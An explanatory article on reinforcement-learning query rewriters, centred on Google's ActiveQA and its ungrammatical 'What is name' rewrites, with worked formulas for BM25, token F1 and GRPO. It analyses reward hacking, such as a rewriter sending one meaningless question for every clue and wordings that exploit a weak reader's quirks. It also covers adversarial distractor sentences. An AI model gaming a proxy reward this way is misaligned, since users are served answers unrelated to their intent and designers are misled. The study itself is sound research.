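# Rewriting users' questions for reward: when an agent exploits a fixed answering system, and how that differs from honest clarification

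## How does an agent that rewrites questions work?

Query rewriting means changing the words of a search or question before a search engine or question-answering program receives it. People do this by hand when a first search gives poor results. Since 2017, researchers have also trained software to do it by scoring the results that each new wording brings back. This software, called a rewriter, sits between a person and a system it cannot change, and with training it learns to favour wordings that score well. Many of those wordings help the person, but others score well because of a flaw in the system or in the scoring. The two kinds can look alike from outside because both raise the score.

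### A search that fails

*Relevance Matters* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the query rewriter at JD.com, one of China's largest online shops. It lists the query "perfume for men" beside two products that shoppers clicked. Both product titles contain "Eau de Toilette" and "Fragrance", but not "perfume". A search engine that ranks products by the words they share with the query could easily miss both. Rewriting the query in the shop's vocabulary, as "men's eau de toilette", would let the engine find them without changing what the shopper wants.

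Mismatches like this are common. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied which words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

A more exact query can produce worse results. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper on Taobao, another Chinese shopping site, who asks for a men's linen blazer within a price range, suitable for a beach wedding, not pure black and without large patterns. A search engine that requires a match on every condition may return nothing. Shoppers learn to expect this, so they type "linen blazer men" and scroll past jackets in the wrong colour or at the wrong price.

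### The four parts

The user has an intent (what they want to know or find now) and types an original query, $q_0$. The rewriter turns $q_0$ into another query, $q$. The fixed system, $f$, is the search engine or answering model that receives $q$ and returns an answer or a list of documents, $f(q)$. The answer reward, $R$, is a number that measures how good the returned material is. The notation follows *Ask the Right Questions* by Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), who built the first agent of this kind for question answering.

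The rewriter can send queries to $f$ and see the results, but it can't see how $f$ works. Sometimes this is because another company owns the search engine, but often the reason is cost. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025), who work on company document search at the Korean telecoms firm LG Uplus, point out in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents* that improving a search engine usually means retraining it and indexing every document again. Training a small program to rewrite queries for the existing engine is cheaper.

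The agent is trained by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, define an agent's policy as its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. Here the action is a rewrite, and the policy $\pi_\theta(q \mid q_0)$ is the probability that the rewriter produces $q$ when it receives $q_0$, where $\theta$ stands for the rewriter's adjustable internal numbers. A rewriter built on a language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole rewrite is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

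### One training step

In the earlier perfume search, let's say the first of the two clicked products is the right result. The rewriter samples four rewrites. The engine runs each one, and the reward depends on how high the right product ranks. The rewrites and ranks below are invented, but the arithmetic is that of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many recent rewriters use.

| Sampled rewrite $q$ | Rank of the right product | Reward | Advantage |
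|---|---|---|---|
| men's eau de toilette | 1st | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| men's fragrance | 3rd | 0.5 | 0 |
| fragrance 50ml | 3rd | 0.5 | 0 |
| perfume gift man | outside the first ten | 0 | −1.41 |

Each rewrite's advantage is its reward minus the group's average (0.5), divided by the group's standard deviation (about 0.35). Training then changes $\theta$ to make rewrites with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, train their rewriters this way, with two standard GRPO limits: a cap on how much any one update can gain from changing a rewrite's probability, and a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The step then repeats many thousands of times with other queries.

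What the whole procedure tries to do fits on one line:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_0)}\big[\,R(f(q) \mid q_0)\,\big]$$

The policy generates a rewrite, the fixed system responds to it, and the response is scored as an answer to the original query. Training aims to make the average score as large as possible. There are too many possible rewrites to compute this average exactly, so it is estimated from a few samples.

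It may seem odd that this works when nobody can look inside $f$. The reason lies in the gradient, the direction in which training should nudge $\theta$. As Buck and colleagues write it, the gradient is the average of

$$R(f(q) \mid q_0)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid q_0).$$

The second factor involves only the rewriter's own probabilities. The fixed system affects only the first factor, which is a single number. The trainer can therefore treat that system as a black box, and needs only its output and a way to score it.

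The system answers $q$, but the reward scores that answer against $q_0$. Suppose the user asks who wrote the song "God's Plan" and the rewriter instead asks for the capital of France. The system returns "Paris", which is correct for $q$ but earns no reward because it is wrong for $q_0$. The rewriter therefore can't cheat just by swapping in an easier question. But the objective uses $q$ only as input to $f$, so two rewrites that produce the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is a clear English question and the other is a string of keywords.

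### Three ways to score an answer

The reward needs a formula, and three turn up again and again.

**Token F1** is for short written answers. *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions, defined it as the overlap between the words of the predicted answer and those of a reference answer, ignoring punctuation, articles and word order. *BOS Summary* (2026) writes out the formula, which is still in use. Precision $P$ is the number of shared words divided by the length of the prediction, recall $R_w$ is the same number divided by the length of the reference, and

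$$F_1 = \frac{2PR_w}{P+R_w}.$$

In one example from *SQuAD*, the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the prediction is "movement of the monsoon trough". Without the article, the prediction has four words, two of which are in the reference, so $P = 0.5$, $R_w = 1$ and $F_1 \approx 0.67$. A sensible answer therefore loses a third of its marks. If the reference were "Henry James" and the prediction "William James", one of the two words in each would match, and the prediction would score 0.5 despite naming the wrong brother.

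**Recall@K** is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first $K$ results. If four paragraphs are relevant and three of them are in the first 40 results, recall@40 is 0.75. The score is the same wherever those three rank within the 40, and the irrelevant results around them don't lower it.

**NDCG@10**, normalised discounted cumulative gain, also depends on the order of the results. Each relevant document in the first ten results adds its relevance grade divided by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, and the score is this total divided by the total for a perfect ordering. With a single relevant document of grade 1, the score is 1 if it ranks first, $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$ if it ranks third, and 0 if it ranks eleventh. These are the rewards in the perfume table. With two such documents, at ranks 1 and 3, the total is 1.5 and the total for a perfect ordering is about 1.63, so the score is 0.92.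 Yuan and colleagues chose NDCG@10 over plain recall because they wanted the right document near the top, where a program that reads the results will use it.

If all four sampled rewrites leave the right document below the cut-off at ten, all four score zero, every advantage is zero, and the rewriter learns nothing from that training step. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) reports that most rewrites miss the cut-off, so it bases its reward on the first 100 results. Wang and colleagues handle a related difficulty by dropping practice queries on which the rewriter already does very well or nearly always fails.

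### An early version for search engines

Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a rewriter for document search before large language models were available for this. Their rewriter picked words instead of composing sentences.

The original query first goes to Lucene, an open-source search engine, which ranks documents using BM25, a standard word-matching formula. The words in the query and in the retrieved documents become candidates for a new query. A neural network assigns each candidate a probability of being selected, the selected words form the new query, and the engine searches again. The reward is recall@40, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top 40 results. Nogueira and Cho stressed that treating the engine as a black box lets an agent learn to use it for tasks the engine's builders never intended. They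 tried three: finding the Wikipedia paragraphs that belong under a section heading, finding the Wikipedia article that answers a clue from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and finding the papers that a given academic paper cites.

Recall@40 rose on all three datasets, from 43.6% to 47.9% for paragraphs, from 23.4% to 33.7% for *Jeopardy!* and from 12.9% to 15.1% for citations. Reinforcement learning explains only part of these gains. On *Jeopardy!*, an older technique that adds likely words from the first search results, without using a reward, reached 30.5%.

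The rewrites do not read naturally. "Daikon Cultivation" became "Daikon Cultivation root seed grow fast-growing Chinese leaves", which retrieved more of the right paragraphs, and every added word is related to growing radishes. The network also gave high probabilities to words like "the", which Nogueira and Cho attribute to their reward because it did not penalise neutral words. Their highest-scoring rewriter produced queries of 47 words on average. A variant that chose words one after another averaged 15 and lost at most half a percentage point of recall on any task, so most of the extra words in the longer queries contributed very little.

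### Where rewriters work today

Most current rewriters are language models that write the new query freely, and the gains can be large. Yuan and colleagues trained a rewriter for BM25 that raised the search method's average NDCG@10 over eleven question sets from 45.0 to 56.9 out of 100.

Shops and video platforms use such models at large scale. JD.com has used the rewriter of Dai and colleagues since August 2025. Taobao's AI search, which serves hundreds of millions of people a month, has used the rewriter of Wang and colleagues since the same month. The Taobao rewriter can deliberately loosen a request, for instance by dropping "quiet" from "quiet portable air conditioner", because a second model then checks each product against what the shopper typed. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-search rewriter at TikTok that was retrained every week for more than five months.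 *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for WeChat's short-video search, which handles over 100 million queries a day.

Rewriters can also work on queries written by other software. *QREF* (2026) places one inside a "deep search" agent, a program that runs many searches to answer one hard question.

### What the objective leaves out

The designers of all these systems want results that serve the user's intent. How well the results do so is the true value, $U$. Designers can seldom measure $U$ directly, so they train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as word overlap with a reference answer, a click, or a rating from another model. Where the proxy and $U$ differ, a rewriter can raise its reward, $R$, without raising $U$. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. When the objective is a training reward, researchers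 usually call this reward hacking. It can happen without ill will or cunning, because training makes high-scoring wordings more probable, whatever the reason for the high score.

Wen and colleagues explain that they could not score a rewrite against a correct one, because no correct rewrite exists and no annotator can reliably judge which of two rewrites is closer to what a user intended. Designers sometimes add reward terms that depend on $q$. At JD.com, the reward includes a factor that favours short rewrites whose characters differ from the original's. This discourages padding and copying, but it does not test whether the question is still the same. For that, JD.com uses another model's estimate of how relevant the retrieved products are to the original query, which is also a proxy.

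A comparison by Nogueira and Cho shows how much a rewriter's output depends on the score used to train it. They gave the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College" to the rewriters trained on their three tasks. The *Jeopardy!* rewriter chose proper names, including "Tunxis" and "Quinebaug". The citation rewriter chose "hospital library arts center cancer center summer programs". The paragraph rewriter chose words such as "serves" and "accreditation". Each selection suits its task, but a person who typed those four words could have wanted any of the three, or something else, such as the college's address. The training objective takes account of what that person meant only as far as the score does.

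## What did the first question-rewriting agent learn?

Buck and colleagues at Google introduced a question-rewriting agent called Active Question Answering, or ActiveQA, in 2017 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. ActiveQA raised the score of the system that answered its questions by nearly a third, but it wrote ungrammatical questions such as "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

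### Quiz clues and a frozen reader

The questions came from SearchQA, a collection of more than 140,000 clues from *Jeopardy!*. Each clue comes with its answer and about 50 text snippets that Google returned for it. *Jeopardy!* clues are deliberately roundabout statements. One reads "This 'Father of Our Country' didn't really chop down a cherry tree", and the answer is George Washington. SearchQA stores the clues without small words such as "the" and "this", so even the original query, $q_0$, is closer to a list of keywords than to a sentence.

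People find the task hard too. *SearchQA* (2017), the paper that introduced the collection, reports a trial with thirteen master's students at New York University, who answered by clicking on words in the snippets. Their answers matched the reference exactly 43.9% of the time. They did much worse than the researchers expected, perhaps because the students got tired.

The fixed system, $f$, was BiDAF (Bi-Directional Attention Flow), a neural network that was among the best reading-comprehension systems of its day. It takes a question and a passage and copies a continuous stretch of the passage as its answer. Buck and colleagues trained BiDAF on SearchQA's training clues and then froze it. To save time, they gave it only the first ten snippets for each clue. For a tenth of the clues, those snippets did not contain the answer, so no wording could have received a full score.

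The snippets always came from Google's search for the original clue, so a rewrite changed the question that BiDAF received but not the text it read. ActiveQA could therefore affect only which words BiDAF copied from the snippets, whereas the shop rewriters can bring new products into the results.

### Learning to paraphrase by translating

A rewriter that starts from random words would almost never earn a reward, so the team first taught it to paraphrase. Because large collections of English questions paired with good rewordings were scarce, they borrowed a method from machine translation. Using United Nations documents in six languages, they trained one network to translate between every pair. Then they had it translate from English into English, which it had not been trained to do.

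The results were poor. Given "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?", the network produced "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" The team then trained it on about 1.5 million pairs from Paralex, a database of question paraphrases, after removing pairs with too few words in common. After this training, it rewrote the same question as "What year did superbowl take place?"

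The rewritten question is nearly good English, but it differs from the original because it covers only the year and no longer specifies which Super Bowl. So the rewriter was dropping parts of people's questions before it received any reward for answers.

### The question that ignored the clue

The team next trained the agent with reinforcement learning, because nobody had a list of clues paired with the wordings that BiDAF handles best. The reward was token F1, which measures the word overlap between BiDAF's answer and the reference. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 64 clues in each.

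The algorithm was REINFORCE, which follows the gradient given earlier, and the team added two terms to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_0)}\big[R(f(q) \mid q_0) - B(q_0)\big] + \lambda\, H\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_0)\big]$$

The baseline, $B(q_0)$, is the current rewriter's average reward on that clue, and training treats it as a fixed number. It serves the same purpose as the group average in the perfume example.

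The last term is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the rewriter spreads its probability over the possible next words:

$$H = -\sum_{t}\sum_{w} p(w \mid w_{<t}, q_0)\,\log p(w \mid w_{<t}, q_0)$$

Here $t$ runs over the positions in the rewrite and $w$ over the vocabulary. A position contributes about 0.69 if the rewriter gives two words a 50% chance each, but only about 0.06 if it gives one word 99% and the other 1%. The bonus therefore slightly rewards the rewriter for spreading probability across words. Its weight, $\lambda$, was only 0.001.

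Buck and colleagues added the bonus because training often settled on a single poor strategy. In one case, the rewriter sent BiDAF the same meaningless question for every clue.

The constant question still earned some reward because BiDAF had the ten snippets that Google had found for the real clue. If the clue is about a peninsula in Alaska, for example, several snippets will probably mention Alaska. BiDAF has also learned from nearly 100,000 training clues what answers tend to look like, so it can sometimes copy out the right name without a usable question. A constant question is probably also easy to learn, since a success on any clue reinforces the same wording.

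A user would then sometimes get the right answer from a system that never received their question. A right answer would get the same reward, $R$, whether or not the system had received the question.

The entropy bonus usually prevented the collapse. A rewriter that always produces the same question has zero entropy and gets no bonus, while one that keeps trying other wordings may find some that use the clue and score higher. But the bonus doesn't depend on the clue, so a rewriter that picked at random from a hundred meaningless questions would also earn a large bonus. The rewriter returned to the clue because BiDAF answered better when the question contained some of it.

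The team also saw a more cautious strategy, in which the rewriter changed the clue as little as possible. This is safe because an exact copy earns the same score BiDAF would get on the original clue.

### Where the eleven points came from

The finished agent wrote 20 rewrites of each clue and sent them all to BiDAF. A second network, the selector, then chose among the answers. It received the original clue, a rewrite and BiDAF's answer, and predicted whether that answer would score above the average for the clue. While preparing the selector's training data, the team removed the clues for which every rewrite had earned the same reward. These made up about half of the data, so for a large share of clues the choice of rewrite did not affect the score.

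The test scores, on 27,248 clues, separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of choosing.

| What BiDAF received | How the final answer was chosen | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original clue | Only one answer | 34.6 |
| The agent's top rewrite | Only one answer | 36.8 |
| 20 rewrites by the agent | Vote weighted by BiDAF's confidence | 39.3 |
| 20 rewrites by the agent | BiDAF's most confident answer | 40.2 |
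| 20 rewrites made without reinforcement learning | Trained selector | 42.8 and 42.9 |
| 20 rewrites by the agent | Trained selector | 45.6 |

The total gain is 11.0 points. (The figure in the 2018 paper's text is 11.4, but the scores in its table differ by 11.0.) The single best rewrite accounts for 2.2 of those points, and the other 8.8 come from asking the question in 20 ways and choosing well among the answers.

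The team added the row for rewrites made without reinforcement learning in response to a reviewer. According to a copy of the ICLR reviews on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the reviewer objected that BiDAF had one attempt at each clue while the agent had 20, and doubted that reinforcement learning was justified at all. The team responded with two comparison systems that had 20 rewrites each, and trained a selector for both. One was the paraphrasing network before reinforcement learning. The other cut each clue down to between three and six of its own words, favouring words that tend to occur together. The reviewer was satisfied and recommended acceptance.

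With a selector, the competitors scored 42.8 and 42.9, achieving about three quarters of the full gain. Reinforcement learning in the rewriter added the last 2.7 points. The team's significance test put the odds of that difference arising by chance below 1 in 100,000, but the difference is much smaller than the headline figure.

A selector that always picked the best available answer would have scored about equally well with any of the three sets of rewrites, so cutting words out of the clue turned up about as many good answers as the trained agent did. Reinforcement learning seems to have made good answers more common or easier to pick out, without making many more reachable.

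In Google's announcement of the code release, *Open Sourcing Active Question Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, Huebscher and Nogueira (2018) gave more credit to the wording, writing that such agents can outperform the underlying system "by asking better questions". The 2.2-point gain from the single best rewrite supports that. Most of the remaining gain is better described as the result of asking more often and choosing well among the answers. The selector that makes this choice would be useful to a user even if every rewrite were plain English.

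The agent also closed two thirds of the gap between BiDAF alone and the human volunteers. Its answers matched the reference exactly 38.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for BiDAF and 43.9% for the volunteers. However, the volunteers were only thirteen students, and they were tired, so they are a weak standard for human performance.

### "What is name"

Huebscher and Nogueira illustrated the method with the question "When was Tesla born?" In their example, the agent also asks "When is Tesla's birthday" and "Which year was Tesla born", then chooses an answer. Both rewordings are clear, and any English speaker would accept them as versions of the same question.

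Buck and colleagues looked at the trained agent's top rewrite for each clue and found that 99.8% began with "What is name". Many repeated the same word several times, and some contained words that don't exist, such as "densey" for "dense".

Their best-known example starts from the clue "Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote 'War and Peace'", whose answer is Leo Tolstoy. SearchQA stores the clue as "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter turned this into "Who influenced count wrote war and peace?" After training, it produced the "gandhi gandhi" question quoted at the start of this section.

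The earlier version reads better, but it leaves out Gandhi and reverses the question, so it seems to ask who influenced Tolstoy. The later version isn't a sentence and drops "count" and "war", but it keeps Gandhi, the influence, the writing and half of the title, so a patient reader could still work out what it is about. A fluent rewrite can therefore be less faithful than an ugly one, and the agent's strange language isn't enough to show that it had abandoned the question.

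The example shows that the rewriter's strange language came from reinforcement learning, not from the keywords. Before that training, it could produce something close to English from the same string of keywords. Nothing in the reward favoured questions that a person could read.

A separate test measured how much of its paraphrasing ability the rewriter had lost. The team used MSCOCO, a set of photographs with five human captions each. They gave the rewriter one caption and compared its output with the other four using BLEU, a score for shared words and short phrases. The rewriter scored 11.4 before reinforcement learning and 8.6 after. Both scores are low, and captions are very different from quiz clues, so the drop is only a rough measure of the loss.

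The rewriter turned the caption "a street light with a red arrow pointing left" into "what is name a street light with red arrow pointing left?" It added its usual opening even though the caption isn't a question, and it did the same in all nine caption examples that the team printed. Whatever effect "What is name" had on BiDAF, the rewriter had learned to add it regardless of the input.

Good English did matter up to a point. When the team skipped the Paralex stage, BLEU fell to 5.0 and the answers to the top rewrites scored at least five points lower. But when they added paraphrases from the question site Quora, BLEU rose slightly to 11.6 and the answers did not improve significantly. An agent that began reinforcement learning from this slightly better paraphraser ended with the same results.

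One ICLR reviewer, sceptical at first, had also noticed the oddity, remarking that the rewrites helped BiDAF find meaningful answers despite being "not semantically correct". The reviewer gave the paper 8 out of 10.

### Finding Alaska

Buck and colleagues also printed BiDAF's answers to some of the rewrites, so readers can see what was rewarded. One clue reads, "The Cleveland Peninsula is about 40 miles northwest of Ketchikan in this state".

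| Source of the question | Question sent to BiDAF | Start of BiDAF's answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as stored | cleveland peninsula 40 miles northwest ketchikan state | "alaska 's community information summary says", then 113 more words | 0.02 |
| Clue cut down to a few words | cleveland peninsula ketchikan | "alaska 's dec 16 , 1997", then 132 more words | 0.01 |
| Rewriter before reinforcement learning | The cleveland peninsula 40 miles? | "ketchikan , alaska", in a passage of about 50 words | 0.04 |
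| Rewriter after reinforcement learning | What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state? | "alaska", and nothing else | 1.0 |

This is close to the largest possible improvement in score, even though BiDAF's answer had included Alaska every time. With the original clue, the answer began with the right word but continued for more than a hundred others.

Token F1 punishes that heavily. The reference answer is one word long. If BiDAF returns $n$ words and one of them is "alaska", precision is $1/n$, recall is 1, and

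$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

For a 119-word answer, this gives about 0.017, which rounds to the 0.02 in the table. The trained rewrite made BiDAF stop after the first word.

A user would prefer the shorter answer, so it improves true value, $U$. But the improvement is much smaller than a jump from 0.02 to 1.0 suggests, since the user would have read "alaska" first in either case.

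The same thing happened with a clue that lists three film roles played by Julia Roberts. BiDAF's answer to the original wording began with her name but ran for about 90 words, which gave it an F1 of 0.04. It returned only her name when given the agent's top rewrite.

The team printed seven clues in this way. The top rewrite beat the original wording on two of them, Alaska and Julia Roberts. BiDAF answered three others correctly with both wordings and the remaining two incorrectly with both. Seven clues are far too few to show how much of the 2.2-point gain came from trimming long answers. The 2.0-point rise in the share of exact matches doesn't show this either. That measure counts a long answer that begins with the right name as wrong, so trimming would raise it too.

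In a second group of examples, one of the 20 rewrites got the right answer, but the selector did not choose it. For the clue "utah jazz retired 12 jersey", BiDAF answered with the basketball player Karl Malone. The rewrite "What is name is name where utah jazz is retired jersey jersey?" produced the correct answer, John Stockton, with an F1 of 1.0.

That rewrite has no number in it. The Utah Jazz retired the jerseys of both men, and the 12 was the only part of the clue that pointed to Stockton. Nobody who saw only the rewrite could have known which player the clue referred to, so the right answer was luck.

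For another clue, by contrast, the more accurate wording earned more. The clue asked about the senator whom Jim Webb defeated in Virginia. When a rewrite misspelled the name as "jug webb", BiDAF answered "jim webb". When an otherwise identical rewrite spelled "jim" correctly, BiDAF gave the right answer, George Allen.

### Old search techniques or a weak reader?

Buck and colleagues concluded that their agent had rediscovered two techniques that search engines had used for decades. One is tf-idf weighting, which gives a word more importance if it is frequent in the text at hand and rare elsewhere. A rewriter can't adjust weights inside BiDAF, but it can emphasize a word by repeating it, such as by writing "state" four times. The other is stemming, which reduces words to a basic form so that more of them match. The agent changed "influenced" to "influence" and "quarries" to "quarry".

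In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers reported that reinforcement learning had given the rewrites better tf-idf values and higher query clarity, a standard measure of how specific a query is, but had made them less fluent. Their explanation was that a reader like BiDAF works much like a search engine, ranking pieces of text by how well they match the question. Huebscher and Nogueira called the agent's strategy "fairly sophisticated, and still somewhat interpretable".

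On this account, ActiveQA did something close to interface adaptation, which means wording a query to suit a particular system without changing the question. People do this when they type keywords into a search box.

The same rewrites can also be read as exploiting BiDAF's very limited language understanding. Writing "state" four times adds no information about the Cleveland Peninsula. "Densey" isn't the stem of any word. The constant question earned reward even though it contained no clue. If BiDAF had understood the text, these changes should have made no difference or made its answers worse.

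These accounts are largely compatible. A reader that mostly matches words will reward good keyword technique, but also nonsense that happens to trigger a match. The accounts differ on what should happen with a better reader. The rewrites should still help it somewhat if they make clues clearer, but the benefit should shrink or vanish if they mainly make up for BiDAF's weaknesses.

In *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (2018), Nogueira and two researchers who had worked on ActiveQA, Bulian and Ciaramita, trained ten rewriters on separate parts of SearchQA. They combined the answers to their rewrites with those for the original clue. With BiDAF as the reader, test F1 rose from 34.6 to 49.0. When they used BERT, a much stronger language model that Google had just released, F1 was 69.1 with or without the rewriters.

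BERT without any rewriters beat BiDAF with ten rewriters by 20 points, and adding the rewriters to BERT did not improve its score. This is the best evidence that ActiveQA's gains depended on a weak reader.

This is not proof, because honest clarification could also have stopped helping. A strong reader may not need a clearer question, just as an expert can answer a badly worded one. And because the original clue was always among the candidates, a system that learned to ignore the rewrites would have tied with BERT alone. Nogueira and colleagues also found that a perfect selector would have reached 75.4 with BERT, so some rewrites did produce better answers than the original clue, but their system could not identify them. Some of that margin is probably luck, as in the John Stockton example, since trying many wordings and keeping the best result afterwards raises the score.

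A more direct test would be to show people the clues beside the rewrites and ask whether each pair poses the same question. Another would be to give the rewrites trained on BiDAF to a different answering system without retraining, since wording that clarifies a clue should be more likely to help the new system than wording that exploits BiDAF's quirks. Buck and colleagues tested their rewrites only on BiDAF and scored its answers by word overlap, so their results show that the agent learned to get higher-scoring answers out of BiDAF, but not how often it was still asking the user's question.

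## Why can odd wording get better results?

A fixed system converts a query into numbers, and wording that looks like nonsense to a person can suit that conversion better than a good sentence does. In keyword search, the conversion uses a formula short enough to check by hand. In a neural network, the process is harder to see, and researchers have mostly worked it out by feeding the network strange text and observing its output.

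### Repetition in keyword search

BM25 scores each document by adding up a contribution from every distinct word $t$ in the query. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, give a widely used version:

$$\text{score}(D,q)=\sum_{t}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,tf_{t,D}}{tf_{t,D}+k_1\,\ell(D)}\cdot\frac{(k_3+1)\,qtf_t}{k_3+qtf_t}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

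IDF measures how rare a word $t$ is, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. The middle factor depends on $tf_{t,D}$, the number of times $t$ occurs in document $D$, and $\ell(D)$ adjusts for the document's length (it equals 1 at average length). This factor levels off as the word is repeated. With $k_1 = 1.2$, a document of average length can get at most 2.2 times the credit for using a word once, however often it repeats the word.

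The last factor depends on $qtf_t$, the number of times the word occurs in the query, and on the constant $k_3$, which sets how much repetition counts. The textbook section *Okapi BM25* suggests a value between 1.2 and 2 for $k_3$, which makes this factor level off too, but calls it unnecessary for short queries. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that many modern search engines let the count grow without limit, so a word typed four times counts four times as much.

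Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 100 contain "daikon" and 1,000 contain "cultivation". The IDF values of the two words are about 9.2 and 6.9. Two documents are of average length. The first contains "daikon" once but not "cultivation", and the second contains "cultivation" once but not "daikon". For the query "daikon cultivation", the first scores 9.2 and the second scores 6.9. The table gives the second document's score when the query repeats "cultivation".

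| Times "cultivation" appears in the query | Repetition ignored ($k_3=0$) | Repetition levels off ($k_3=2$) | Repetition counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |

The daikon document's score stays at 9.2 throughout, so typing "cultivation" twice reverses the ranking unless the engine ignores repetition altogether. Counting each repetition in full does little harm when people write the queries, because they rarely repeat a word. A rewriter doesn't share that habit and can use repetition to set the weight of each word.

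The same formula doesn't include word order or grammar, so a list of keywords loses nothing by lacking them. Very common words add almost nothing to the score. Spelling also has to match. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "carryforward" and "carryforwards", which BM25 can treat as different words.

Repetition can also be honest. *Ontology-Guided Query Expansion for Biomedical Document Retrieval using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that adds a passage written by a language model to the user's query before a BM25 search. The system writes the original query five times before the passage so that the user's words outweigh the generated ones. The resulting query looks ridiculous, but the repetition keeps the search closer to what the user asked.

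In long queries, though, repetition is often accidental. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested a variant of BM25 in which the weight of a repeated query word levels off and rare words get extra weight. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries often run to several sentences, average NDCG@10 rose from 13.7 to 14.8. The gain mostly did not carry over to five other benchmark suites.

### Inside a neural reader

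BiDAF, the reader that ActiveQA queried, has no such formula. In *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018) examined the agent's top rewrites for about 12,000 clues and suggested three reasons why the rewrites worked.

One is attention, the step in which the reader compares every word of the passage with every word of the question. For passage word $i$ and question word $j$ it computes a similarity $s_{ij}$, then turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

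$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

If a four-word question includes "state", and a passage word has similarity 2 to "state" and 0 to the other three words, "state" gets a weight of $7.39/(7.39+3)$, or 0.71. If the question contains "state" four times, the copies together get $29.56/(29.56+3)$, or 0.91. (This is a simplification, because in BiDAF the neighbouring words also change each copy's similarity a little.) Repeating a word therefore has roughly the same effect as in BM25. Each word appeared 1.03 times on average in the stored clues and 1.2 times in the trained agent's rewrites.

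Spelling is another reason odd wording can work. BiDAF builds its representation of a word partly from the word's letters, so the invented word "densey" ends up close to "dense". A model with a fixed word list would have treated it as unknown. Related forms of the same word appeared in 12.5% of the rewrites, and each extra form gives the system another chance to match the passage.

The last explanation is that BiDAF has learned to expect certain kinds of answers. Nearly every answer in the quiz data is the name of something, such as Micronesia or pizza. Buck and colleagues speculate that this is why the agent opened almost every question with "What is name". The phrase adds no information about the clue, but it may push BiDAF towards text that looks like a name. All three explanations are plausible but untested. The study compared wordings, but it did not check whether deleting a repetition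 or an opening changed BiDAF's answer.

### Readers that barely read

Other researchers did run experiments of that kind on reading-comprehension models, and found that the models used surprisingly little of the question.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the passage in each of 1,000 SQuAD examples and left the questions unchanged. To write the sentence, a program changed some key words in a copy of the question, made up an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. The question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that answered the original question. Jia and Liang then tried up to five versions of each sentence on each model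 and kept the most damaging.

The added sentence lowered average F1 across sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. In a closer analysis of four of them, including two versions of BiDAF, 96.6% of failures were answers copied from that sentence. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from keeping the worst of several attempts. When one sentence was chosen at random instead, human F1 was 89.2, while BiDAF's fell from 75.5 to 45.7.

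In a harsher version that ignored grammar, a search program built a ten-word string from common words and words from the question, changing one word at a time to push the expected F1 as low as possible. BiDAF's F1 fell to 4.8. ActiveQA's training is nearly the reverse of this search, because it uses the same reader and the same score but tries to raise the score.

The nonsense strings were also less effective than the grammatical sentences against a model they weren't tuned on. Strings tuned against BiDAF lowered the F1 score of another model, Match-LSTM, from 71.4 to 58.4, while grammatical sentences chosen to fool BiDAF lowered Match-LSTM's score to 32.7.

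*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) re-examined 100 of these grammatical examples. The added sentence failed to fool the model when the sentence lacked a content word that the model relied on heavily in the question. So the models were matching words, and the distracting sentences worked by including the words the models relied on.

Jia and Liang also noticed that BiDAF sometimes gave absurdly long answers. It predicts the start and end of an answer separately, so a distraction can move the end without moving the start. That probably explains the quiz answer that began with "alaska" and ran for more than a hundred words. ActiveQA's rewrite may have only moved the end point back.

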